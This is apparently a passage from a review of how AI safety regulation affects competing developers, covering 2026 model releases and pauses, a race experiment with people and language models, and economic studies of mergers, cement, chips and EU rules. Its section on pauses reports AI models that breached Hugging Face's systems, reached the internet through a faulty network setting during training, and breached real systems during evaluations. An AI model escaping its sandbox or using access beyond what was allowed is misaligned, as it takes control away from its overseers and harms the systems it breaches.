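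OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), also commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. But regulators could treat an agreement between developers to pause as an illegal restriction of output, and Felstead argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter cooperation even if the fear is unfounded. A company may therefore decide not to follow a rival's pause because it fears antitrust action, and b could rise if antitrust guidance changed.

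### The releases of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used index of model performance, and Google released new models including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, describes the Anthropic and Google releases as competitive responses. He mentions speculation that American developers keep trained models in reserve for such occasions, but says no public evidence confirms it.

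If Anthropic did bring forward the release of Opus 5, and tested it less as a result, then the two companies' testing times are complements. But Anthropic can't have trained a frontier model in a few days, so Kimi K3 could have affected only the release date. Anthropic also had less reason to respond than the order of the releases suggests. Kimi K3 ranked third on the index when it came out, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did undercut Anthropic on price, at $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, which performed about as well, and $50 for Fable 5.

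When companies release models often, their releases often fall close together by chance. Suppose four rivals each release a model every four weeks, on unrelated dates. In the week after any event, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one of them releases a model and a 26 percent chance that at least two do. Choosing to study the July sequence because it looks like a reaction also introduces selection bias, since coincidental releases can look the same.

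Share prices suggest that Anthropic was not Moonshot's closest rival. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35 percent and 17 percent respectively, while futures linked to Anthropic fell by 1.8 percent and those linked to OpenAI by 5 percent. Taboga doesn't treat these falls as effects of Kimi K3, because over the same days companies reported earnings, investors repriced chip stocks more widely, and the war between the United States and Iran escalated. Still, the falls are a reason to look for the strongest reactions at Zhipu and MiniMax instead of at whichever company released a model next.

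Some responses take much longer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and run, in January 2025, and OpenAI released downloadable models of its own that August. Taboga counts OpenAI's release as part of the American response. A researcher who watched for only a month would have missed it, but one who watches for seven months risks counting releases that had other causes.

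### The pauses after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The following month, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level of skill in cyberattacks (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind.

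On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

That pause has ended, but OpenAI had not returned to its earlier pace by 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company as "pacing the development and release of our models" and names GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back.

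OpenAI attributed all this to its own incidents, its assessment of Astra and its safety standards, not to anything a rival had done. At a press briefing covered by Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, mentioned preparing for similar developments outside OpenAI, but he gave this as a reason for urgency about safety, not for matching another developer's pause.

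Dario Amodei's call in September for developers to slow down came after the August pauses, so it can't have caused them. It may have influenced the November statement and what OpenAI did later, but OpenAI's pauses may equally have influenced Amodei.

The best candidate for a real response came after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face breach, when Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic may well have looked harder because of OpenAI's news. If so, OpenAI influenced Anthropic through Bueno de Mesquita and Tyson's informational channel, and a law that made OpenAI test for longer wouldn't prompt Anthropic to do the same search.

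In October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and organised it around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted that this echoed the written "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide its models. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, but CNA also pointed to the scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face incident, which could have prompted the revision by itself.

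Shared causes like this could produce a wave of caution even if b were zero. An incident at one company alarms the public about all of them, and governments put pressure on several companies at once. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union, and Anthropic's policy mentions the same Californian law. Correlated shocks of this kind gave the regression of one developer's testing on the other's the wrong sign.

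The 11-day pause comes closest to a natural experiment, because the faulty setting at OpenAI presumably had nothing to do with its rivals' plans. If rivals changed their schedules afterwards, that would be some evidence about b. But even with a slope of 0.5, a rival would have delayed its work by only five or six days, which researchers could hardly distinguish from the usual variation in release dates. They would also need to check why any rival paused. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3, but only because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

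### A race between two people

A laboratory experiment can remove the influence of shared incidents and government pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a company forward one step, while choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more in that round.

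The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the players split it if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

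The prize gives players a strong reason to match an unsafe choice. In a nine-round race with the 90 percent maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player's expected earnings rise to about 99 and the other's fall to 8.6. The other player can restore the tie by also choosing Unsafe once, which raises their expected earnings to about 54.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60, and expected a person's general willingness to take risks to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. (They added the 10 percent group later.)

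They then explored 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they hadn't planned to test. The most robust was that people tended to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient in the regression was 0.640, which means that the odds of choosing Unsafe were e^0.640, or about 1.9, times as high. (This figure is for a player who chose Safe in the previous round.)

The size of the response depends on the statistical model. The table also shows what each estimate would imply for AI rules if developers behaved like these players. This calculation uses the rise in the chance of an unsafe choice as the slope b, so a rise from 50 to 65 percent gives a slope of 0.15.

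| Statistical model | Coefficient on opponent's unsafe choice | Odds multiplied by | A 50% chance of Unsafe becomes | Universal effect divided by difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without interactions between past choices | 0.863 | 2.4 | 70% | 1.5 |
| With those interactions | 0.640 | 1.9 | 65% | 1.4 |
| Preregistered model, in which pairs can differ in their overall tendency | 0.282 | 1.3 | 57% | 1.2 |

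The 0.282 also just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.057.

None of these numbers cleanly measures cause and effect, because nobody assigned the opponents' choices at random. An opponent's last move depends partly on what the player did earlier. Suppose half of all players choose Unsafe 70 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent, whatever their opponents do, and each opponent copies the player's previous move. Among players who have just chosen Unsafe, those whose opponent also just chose Unsafe choose it again 64 percent of the time, and the rest do so 50 percent of the time. The odds differ by a factor of about 1.8, although these players are ignoring their opponents. The difference arises because the opponent's move repeats the player's own earlier move, and that earlier move is a clue to which half the player belongs to.

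The data give some reason to doubt this particular explanation. If players had fixed habits like these, a player's own last choice would predict their next one as well as the opponent's last choice does, but in the main regressions the player's own last choice predicts almost nothing. So at least some of the association probably reflects real responses, though Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating it as causal. An experiment with computer opponents that moved at random would test this much better.

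The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players in pairs where both had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. But the p-value is 0.048 or 0.113, depending on whether the regression includes the player's first choice, and the simplest regression shows a weak association in the opposite direction. The paper is also inconsistent about the 10 percent group. According to one caption, this group chose Unsafe less often than the others, but the regressions and discussion suggest the opposite.

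A more serious limitation for studying regulation is that both players in a pair always faced the same maximum risk. Raising it for both resembles a universal rule, and the increase from 60 to 90 percent had no measurable effect. The researchers could imitate a partial rule and measure its spillover directly by raising the risk for only one player and observing the other. Even then, strangers playing an online game may respond differently from companies.

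### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared how seven language models played the same game with how people played it in the original experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

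GPT-5.4-nano nearly matches the human average, but its choices follow a different pattern from people's. Pham and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the state of the race. The opponent's last move carried about half the weight in the predictions for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap in progress mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models, while GPT-5.4-nano had no single strong predictor. In several models, the association between choices and the opponent's move or race position was weak, reversed or impossible to estimate reliably.

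People also varied more in how they played than Claude Opus 5 did. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all eleven, while the Claude Opus 5 players showed only two.

Even for a single model, the prompt could change whether it chose Unsafe more often when last or when leading. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt gave the company's executive a strong appetite for risk, the model chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading.

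Some language models may fail to track the state of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. They call their results exploratory. A researcher who used language models as substitutes for AI companies could get a different answer about how companies respond to rivals by switching models or rewriting the prompt.

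### Different signs for different choices

The evidence leans towards complements for published safeguards and for the choice between speed and care. The written conditions imply complements, and people in the experiment tended to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own. If AI companies responded about as strongly as those people did, the effect of a universal rule would be 20 to 50 percent larger than the difference-in-differences estimate. That would be a moderate error, but there is little reason to expect companies with billions of dollars at stake to respond to the same degree.

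For other choices, b may be close to zero. OpenAI's pauses seem to have resulted from its own problems, and Anthropic says it will keep some safeguards regardless of what its rivals do.

Substitutes are most plausible when one leading developer faces a long delay, because its rivals then have months to win over its customers. Anthropic's rewritten policy accounts for the possibility that others would press ahead. OpenAI's 11-day and two-week pauses were too short to test this. Its decision to hold back GPT‑6.1 Astra may provide a better test if the delay is long enough and researchers can separate rivals' reactions to it from the effects of industry-wide alarm. For now, the sign of b is least certain for a rule that holds back a single leader for months.

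A company could respond in both directions at once. While a rival was delayed, the company might copy the rival's new safeguards but shorten its own testing to release sooner. A researcher could then correctly find complements by counting published safeguards, or substitutes by counting weeks of testing. Anyone evaluating an AI law therefore needs to estimate the response separately for each choice the law is meant to change.

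## Whether estimated models predict what regulation does

Economists disagree about how far to trust structural models. Advocates say that only these models can predict the effect of an untried rule. Critics say that a model's assumptions largely determine its predictions, which therefore mainly reflect what the analyst already believed.

The best-known exchange appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2010. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that empirical economics had become more credible because researchers now looked for experiments or events that resembled them. They thought industrial organisation, the field that studies competition between firms, was lagging. Its researchers forecast the effects of mergers with elaborate models, and readers could not easily tell which facts in the data drove the results. Angrist and Pischke wanted more studies of how prices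 had changed after past mergers.

Nevo and Whinston (2010), in *Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics*, replied that structural methods had also improved, and that better models had contributed to the same gain in credibility. They pointed out that a regulator ruling on a proposed merger can't just use the average effect of earlier ones. Those mergers involved other firms and products, and regulators had allowed them, often because they looked harmless. Even deciding which of them are relevant takes a model.

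This shows that a regulator needs a model, but the model could still be wrong. To find out whether it is right, researchers have to compare its predictions with what happened.

### Merger forecasts and the prices that followed

Mergers provide the most direct tests. In a *merger simulation*, the analyst estimates how readily customers switch between products, assumes that each firm sets the prices that maximise its profit, and recalculates prices with two of the firms under one owner. If the merger goes ahead, researchers can compare the predicted prices with the actual ones.

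In 2006, Craig Peters compared simulated fare changes with actual ones for five American airline mergers of the 1980s. For Northwest and Republic, the simulation predicted that fares would rise by about 20 percent, but they rose by about 7 percent. For Continental and People Express, it predicted a rise of about 6 percent, but fares rose by about 29 percent. In 2013, Matthew Weinberg and Daniel Hosken tested simulations of two mergers between makers of consumer goods. The simulations underestimated the price rise for motor oil and overestimated it for breakfast syrup.

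These errors go in both directions, so a regulator could not fix them with a single correction, as it could if every forecast were too low by a third. Peters traced the largest part of his errors to changes in the airlines' costs or in how they competed, not to mistakes about what passengers wanted. This is discouraging for forecasts about AI, because a new rule may well change how developers compete.

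Models have predicted better in other tests. Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven studied a merger of painkiller makers in Sweden. A simulation had predicted a large price increase, and the merging firms raised their prices by 40 percent. Some rivals raised prices by more than 10 percent, so an analyst who used those rivals as the comparison group would have estimated the merger's effect at less than 30 percentage points. Canen and Song's forecast for the repeal of the Wright Amendment also did well.

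The successful and failed predictions all come from markets with published prices and many separate routes or products. A merger is also fairly simple to model because the analyst knows exactly which firms will share an owner, whereas a safety rule changes costs that outsiders can't see.

### Cement and the Clean Air Act

*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) used a structural model to evaluate the 1990 Amendments to the US Clean Air Act after they had taken effect. The Amendments covered cement plants nationwide, so there was no unregulated group for comparison.

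Cement suits the method because the United States has many nearly separate cement markets. Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers ship more than four-fifths of it less than 200 miles. Ryan had data on 27 of these markets over about two decades, including prices, quantities and the capacity of each plant. The median market had four firms.

The Amendments required existing plants to obtain operating permits, and new plants had to pass an additional environmental certification. Regulators took 12 years to issue final requirements for the newly covered pollutants, so in the meantime the law mainly affected the cost of building a new plant and hardly affected the cost of making cement.

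Each year in the game, existing firms decide whether to close or change their capacity, and potential entrants decide whether to build. Each firm knows its rivals' capacities, but it knows only its own cost of building or closing that year. The active firms then compete by choosing how much cement to sell. Ryan used the two-step method of Bajari, Benkard and Levin to estimate the costs that would make the firms' observed behaviour profitable, separately for the years before and after 1990.

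Ryan's data contain 15 market entries before 1990 and four afterwards. In the model, the drop results from a 22 percent rise in the average cost of entry, from about $183 million to $223 million. The estimated cost of expanding a plant was $230 per ton of yearly capacity before the law and did not clearly change afterwards. Accounting estimates are around $200, so the model's estimate was close even though Ryan had no data on what firms spent on expansion.

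He then solved the game with the old and the new entry costs, for a typical market that starts with two firms and has room for four. Over 200 simulated years, the higher entry costs reduce the number of years with four active firms from about 132 to 78. Cement costs about $1.50 a ton more. Consumers lose about $63 million in present value, but the larger of the two original firms gains about $33 million, because fewer competitors arrive.

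The overall loss is about $30 million per market, or $810 million across all 27, with a standard error of $486 million. Ryan also gives an upper figure of $3.2 billion, which he says has little merit as a national estimate. It comes from simulating markets that start with no firms, so it would be the cost of rebuilding the entire industry. Neither figure includes the benefits of cleaner air.

A *static* analysis, which holds the number of firms and their capacity fixed, would count the cost of permits and certification as a loss to existing producers. In Ryan's simulation, a large producer gains as long as its permit costs less than $33 million, and the Environmental Protection Agency expected these costs to stay below $5 million per plant. The static analysis therefore gets the sign of the effect wrong for the firms it seems best suited to, and it leaves out the harm to consumers. A costly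 licence for new AI developers could benefit existing ones in the same way.

But Ryan's model did not predict any of this in 1990, because it needed data from after the law to measure the new entry costs. The estimated rise of about $40 million is at least four times the $5 million to $10 million that industry sources expected certification to add. Ryan infers the rise from the fall in entry, so anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990 would be counted as a cost of the law. This part of the study is a before-and-after comparison of 19 entries, and the model can't make that comparison more reliable. The model adds the next step, from fewer entrants to higher prices and larger profits.

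### When production moves to firms outside the rule

Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, extended the cement model to predict how a price on carbon dioxide, which the United States has never adopted, would affect American cement producers. The price would be a partial rule, because foreign producers who ship cement to the United States wouldn't pay it. Imports had recently supplied more than a fifth of the market.

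At a carbon price of $21 a ton, a static version of the model predicts almost no change in overall welfare. If firms can also close plants and stop investing, and the government auctions the emission permits, the predicted welfare loss is more than $1 billion. Domestic capacity shrinks, the remaining producers have more power to raise prices, and some emissions move abroad with production. Fowlie and colleagues find that the government could reduce the loss by taxing the carbon in imports or by giving domestic firms free permits in proportion to their output.

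Fowlie and colleagues say in their working paper that making producers pay the full social cost of their emissions would cause large welfare losses over a wide range of assumptions about climate damage. The abstract of the published version is more cautious, saying that the two distortions they study "can result" in losses. The United States has no national carbon price, so nobody can compare the forecast with how the industry responds to one.

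Michael Greenstone's 2002 study of earlier Clean Air Act rules instead measures the effects of a rule that was in force, without a model of competition. From the 1970s, US counties with air dirtier than a federal standard had to regulate polluting plants more strictly than other counties did. Greenstone compared the growth of polluting industries in the two kinds of county. Relative to the other counties, the strictly regulated ones lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in these industries between 1972 and 1987.

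The phrase "relative to the others" matters because some of the plants may have moved. For example, one of two counties might lose 100 jobs because of strict regulation.

| Jobs that move to the other county | Gap between the counties | National loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 140 | 60 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 |

The measured gap is largest when jobs only move and the country as a whole loses none. Greenstone recognised this and presented his numbers as relative losses that may overstate the national loss. He didn't estimate how many jobs had moved.

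Greenstone's estimate is credible, but it doesn't answer the national question. Fowlie and colleagues estimate the quantity that would answer it, for a policy that nobody has observed. Their model can separate lost production from relocated production because it includes an explicit supply curve for imports, so an error in that curve would make the split wrong. For AI, the corresponding curve would describe how much more unregulated developers would train and sell when regulated ones slow down.

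### Intel, AMD and the pace of innovation

Computer chips are closer to AI than cement is, because cement hardly changes from one decade to the next and its producers aren't racing to improve it. In 2011, Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated a dynamic game between Intel and AMD in which both firms choose prices and research spending, and consumers decide when to replace their computers. They asked what would have happened if AMD hadn't existed.

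The study found that without a rival, Intel would have improved its chips 4.2 percent faster. Consumers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because Intel would have charged more. Chips are durable, and people who already own a computer buy a new one only if it is clearly better, so a monopolist has to keep improving its chips to compete with the ones it has already sold. It can also charge more for each improvement than a firm with a rival can.

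This result gives little basis for expecting a merger between AI developers to speed up the race. The main reason for the result is much weaker in AI, because most customers rent access to a language model by the month or by the token, so they don't own an old one that still works for free. Downloadable models are more like chips in this respect.

Goettler and Gordon could estimate the race between chipmakers because chip performance, prices and research spending are on record. Performance and price are reasonably easy to observe for AI models too, but safety effort isn't. Their model also doesn't include shortcuts that speed up a release but risk an accident.

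### Why developers give models away

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate a dynamic model of AI developers. They study how open developers choose to make their AI models, meaning how freely others can download, inspect, adapt and run them, and ask why a company would give away something so expensive to build.

The data cover 95 open models from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, from July 2023 to October 2025. Each model's openness score, from 0 to 1, is the average of six features, such as its licence and what its owner disclosed about the training data. Adoption is measured by the number of developers who built on the model each month on Hugging Face.

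In the game, the owner first chooses how open to make its model, and then outside developers choose which model to build on. More adopters bring the owner some revenue now, for instance from hosting. They also produce data, bug reports and techniques that help the owner improve its next model. Jamison and Yu estimate that 100 more adopters raise the next model's quality by 0.05, on a scale where the best model in the data scores 0.575.

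An owner should keep increasing openness until the cost of a little more equals the benefit:

κ O = φ X₁ + ν X₂

O is openness, and κ sets how quickly its cost rises, for example because rivals can copy more. X₁ is the number of adopters that slightly more openness would attract now, and φ is the value of each adopter to the owner. X₂ is the improvement those adopters would bring to the next model, and ν is the value of that improvement. Jamison and Yu find that the short-run part, φX₁, covers less than half of the cost. They conclude that owners open their models mainly to improve later ones.

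This account is plausible, but the estimates behind it are fragile. Nobody observes κ, so Jamison and Yu first assume a value for φ and find the κ that best fits the owners' choices if only short-run revenue matters. They then hold κ fixed and estimate φ and ν from the equation above. The estimated φ should be close to the value they assumed.

| φ assumed at the start | Resulting cost parameter κ | φ estimated at the end |
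|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00155 | 0.0000009 |
| 2.5 (main analysis) | 105.41 | 0.0303 |
| 5 | 210.87 | 0.0606 |

In the main analysis, the final φ is about 80 times smaller than the value used to find the costs. Jamison and Yu report that repeating the procedure until the two values agree is numerically unstable. They argue that the starting value changes only the scale of the results, since the long-run part remains larger in every version. That may be enough for their question, but a regulator who needed to know how much a fine would change the owners' choices would need κ, which varies here by a factor of more than 100,000.

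The short-run and long-run benefits are also hard to separate, because both depend on the same new adopters. Jamison and Yu acknowledge that X₂ is close to a rescaled copy of X₁. Neither benefit can explain the owner's choice for the best open models. Their estimates imply that openness attracts adopters only if a model's quality is below about 0.43. Above that, more openness reduces adoption, so both terms on the right-hand side are negative while the cost is still positive.

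Rivals enter the model by taking adopters. Each AI model's share of adopters, s, depends on how attractive it is compared with all the others, as in a logit. In the equation, the benefit of more openness is proportional to s(1 − s). If a rival opens up and cuts that share from 10 to 8 percent, s(1 − s) falls from 0.09 to about 0.074, so the owner gains less from openness and should choose less of it. For any AI model with less than half the market, openness is therefore a strategic substitute whenever it attracts adopters. The formula for market shares determines this sign of the slope b, so evidence about how Meta reacted to DeepSeek could not have changed it.

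This is a concrete case of the critics' complaint, and it would matter a great deal if someone used the model to forecast a rule's effects. Jamison and Yu use it only to explain past choices, and they leave out the entry of new owners and the strategies of closed developers such as Anthropic. Openness doesn't measure safety, and a rule that changed it could make AI safer or more dangerous, because outsiders can inspect an open AI model for flaws but can also remove its safeguards.

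### What customers want from a language model

Structural models of competition usually start with demand, where the evidence on AI is better. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) uses votes from LMArena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous language models and choose the one they prefer. Anonymity and random pairing avoid the common problem of users favouring a company they already like.

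Caoui estimates from about 129,000 comparisons in English that the value of the available models to the average user rose by 38 to 54 percent between July 2024 and July 2025. The lower figure assumes that people pick the best model for each request, and the higher figure assumes that they stay with a single company. A survey had put the value of language models at $98 per user per month in 2024, so the gain is $37 to $53 a month. Improvements in the models' intelligence account for 61 percent of the gain, and the rest comes from things like tone and formatting.

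Figures like these could help a regulator estimate what a delay costs. If value grew steadily over the year, a rule that held every release back by one month would cost each user roughly $3 to $4 for each month that the models stayed behind. (LMArena attracts technically minded people who may notice improvements that others don't, so the true cost could be lower.)

The votes are much less informative about the commercial return to safety. Users strongly disliked tentative answers, which suggests that a developer could lose customers by making its model sound more cautious. But how confident a model sounds is not a reliable sign of how much it was tested. People comparing two anonymous answers can't see how either model was tested, and they pay nothing for their choice, so their votes don't measure what they would pay for a safer model.

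*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper about a service that lets software developers switch easily between models, does include prices. The paper groups each provider's models into price-and-quality tiers and follows them for 27 weeks. If the price of one product rises by 10 percent, demand rises by about 1.3 percent for a typical rival of the same kind (both open or both proprietary) and by less than 0.1 percent for a rival of the other kind.

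If this holds elsewhere, a rule that raises one proprietary developer's prices will mostly send customers to other proprietary developers. Open developers might then serve as the distant comparison group that Butts's design requires. But they would also have to be distant in other ways, because a developer can react to a rival's new model even if the two share few customers.

Lisk's estimates also show why it is hard to build a full structural model from estimates of demand. In the preferred version, a 10 percent price rise reduces a product's own sales by only about 8 percent, so the seller's revenue would increase. A company that maximised its current profit would already have raised the price. Either AI companies are holding prices down to win customers for later, or the estimate is off. Under a different assumption about the size of the market, the fall in sales is about 11 percent. Merger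 simulations assume that firms maximise current profit, and an analyst who assumed that here would get nonsensical estimates of the companies' costs.

### What a model of safety regulation lacks

The largest gap is the cost of safety work. In the earlier example with a public testing laboratory, c set how much a developer lost by departing from its preferred 4 weeks of testing, and k set how much it lost by differing from its rival. When the same penalty, worth t per week, applies to both developers, their testing times stay equal, so k has no effect and testing rises by t/c. Halving c therefore doubled the effect from 6 weeks to 12. A forecast for a universal rule could be badly wrong if its estimate of c were wrong, even if researchers had measured rivalry perfectly.

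Outsiders know little about c. Most of it is probably what a developer loses by releasing later, with salaries and computing time making up the rest. Ryan could infer the cost of building a cement plant because he observed hundreds of expansion decisions, in many markets, by firms whose capacity was on record. To do the same for testing, researchers would need a record of how long each developer tested each model and what it lost by waiting.

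They would also need to know how much developers gain financially from safety. A hospital might pay more for a well-tested model, and an insurer might charge the model's developer less, but none of the demand estimates above measures either effect. They could estimate both by comparing contracts before and after a developer publishes an independent safety evaluation, if the evaluation's timing was unrelated to the model's quality.

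Finally, the estimation methods assume that firms compete in the same way throughout the period the data cover. Ryan had two decades of cement data and still had to assume that all 27 markets were in the same equilibrium. In Lisk's 27 weeks of data, the number of active models rose from 31 to 51 and usage tripled. A longer period of AI data would provide more observations, but firms may have competed differently when the earlier ones were recorded.

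More data won't fix that problem quickly, but researchers could find out how serious it is by publishing a model's forecast before a rule takes effect and comparing it with the outcome. The forecast would include what unregulated developers will do. Researchers have tested merger simulations against outcomes for twenty years, but no estimated model of AI safety regulation has yet produced a forecast that could be tested this way.

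## What studies of AI rules have measured, and what new laws allow

Even if a model produced such a forecast, researchers would have little to compare it with. Studies of AI rules mostly record when products reach a market, how people work without those products, or how many patents firms file. These outcomes are real effects of regulation, but they don't measure changes in how carefully a developer tests its models, and most of the studies leave out how rivals responded.

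### Late releases in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

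Using public sources, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases primarily to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The 68 cases probably count the EU and the UK separately, since 11 percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially as it applies to training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything.

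Public explanations often come from the companies, which have reasons to blame regulators. But the finding can hold despite a fair number of mistakes. If ten of the 56 cases were really products that weren't ready, regulation would still account for two-thirds of the total.

The study compares the same model in different markets, which removes anything that delays a release everywhere, such as a training run that finishes late. But this also removes the Brussels effect, because the gap is zero if European rules make a company hold a model back in every market. The 11 percent is the share of releases that reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and the share that European rules delayed could be higher or lower.

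The US also restricts AI, so it is not an unregulated baseline. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the version of Mythos it had offered to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

A late release also isn't evidence that a model is safer. Claude 3 Opus was the top-ranked model when its web app reached the EU 71 days late, but European software developers could build on the model as soon as American developers could. The delay doesn't imply that anyone tested the model further.

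The comparison between the EU and the UK is more informative about causes because their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, similar laws can affect developers quite differently, and a researcher who codes both jurisdictions as "regulated" will miss the difference.

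The study doesn't estimate how rivals responded, but a researcher could use its dates to check whether Google tended to launch sooner or later in the EU when Meta had withheld a model there. Such a response would be a spillover within the European market, which a comparison with the US can't separate from the law's direct effect on Google.

### Italy without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban later that month, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Two groups of economists treated the ban as a natural experiment, using difference-in-differences to compare software developers in Italy with those in neighbouring or similar countries. Both measured activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

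| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban, four weeks after |
| Main finding | Less experienced users produced more and better code without ChatGPT | Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4 percent |

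The two studies have conflicting findings on whether ChatGPT helped novices. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found that less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found that access raised productivity most for novices, while more experienced developers gained more in sharing knowledge and learning new skills. The different study periods may explain part of the conflict, since a few days is a short time to see a tool's effect on software that takes weeks to write.

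The estimand in both cases is the effect on Italian programmers of losing one chatbot while programmers elsewhere kept it. Other tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant, still worked in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative signs that Italians got round the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. If a fifth of the users had kept their access this way, an average fall of 6.4 percent would mean a fall of 8 percent among those who lost it. (Bonabi and colleagues argue that such workarounds made little difference to their results.)

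Interference is possible here too, because programmers in different countries work on the same GitHub projects. An Italian's missing contribution could leave a French colleague with nothing to review, which would make the estimated loss too small, or with extra work to take over, which would make it too large.

For research on AI companies, the relevant response to the ban was OpenAI's. It addressed the regulator's concerns within a month, and its rivals may have looked at their own privacy practices as a result. Neither study set out to measure how developers responded, so the 6.4 percent figure is not an estimate of regulation's effect on AI developers.

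### Medical devices and patents

An industry with many companies is easier to study. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) looked at AI-enabled medical devices before and after the AI Act was announced, using six years of data on regulatory approvals, patent filings and venture capital. It found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that one data source showed a difference in averages between EU and non-EU countries.

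This is some evidence against the claim that the announcement alone would drive device makers out of Europe, but a modest effect is easy to miss in data like these. If regulators approve 100 devices a year, chance alone typically moves the count by about ten, so a real 10% fall would be hard to detect. An enforced rule could also have a different effect from an announcement.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, used 4.7 million European patent applications to study the AI Act and two earlier sets of EU rules, on data protection and the environment. They compared the EU with the United States and, using *synthetic control*, with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the EU's trend before a rule. The mix represents what would have happened in the EU without the rule. They found that EU innovation did not decline in absolute terms after any of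 the rules, and that the EU outperformed the US in AI patents.

A test for an absolute decline can miss suppressed innovation. If patent filings would have risen from 100 to 120 without a rule but rose only to 110 with it, the rule suppressed innovation. Synthetic control is meant to detect this, but it requires that the rule not affect the comparison countries. American companies have to follow the AI Act when they sell in Europe. If the Act had cut AI patenting by 5 percent in Europe and 8 percent in America, comparing the two would make it seem that the Act had increased patenting in Europe.

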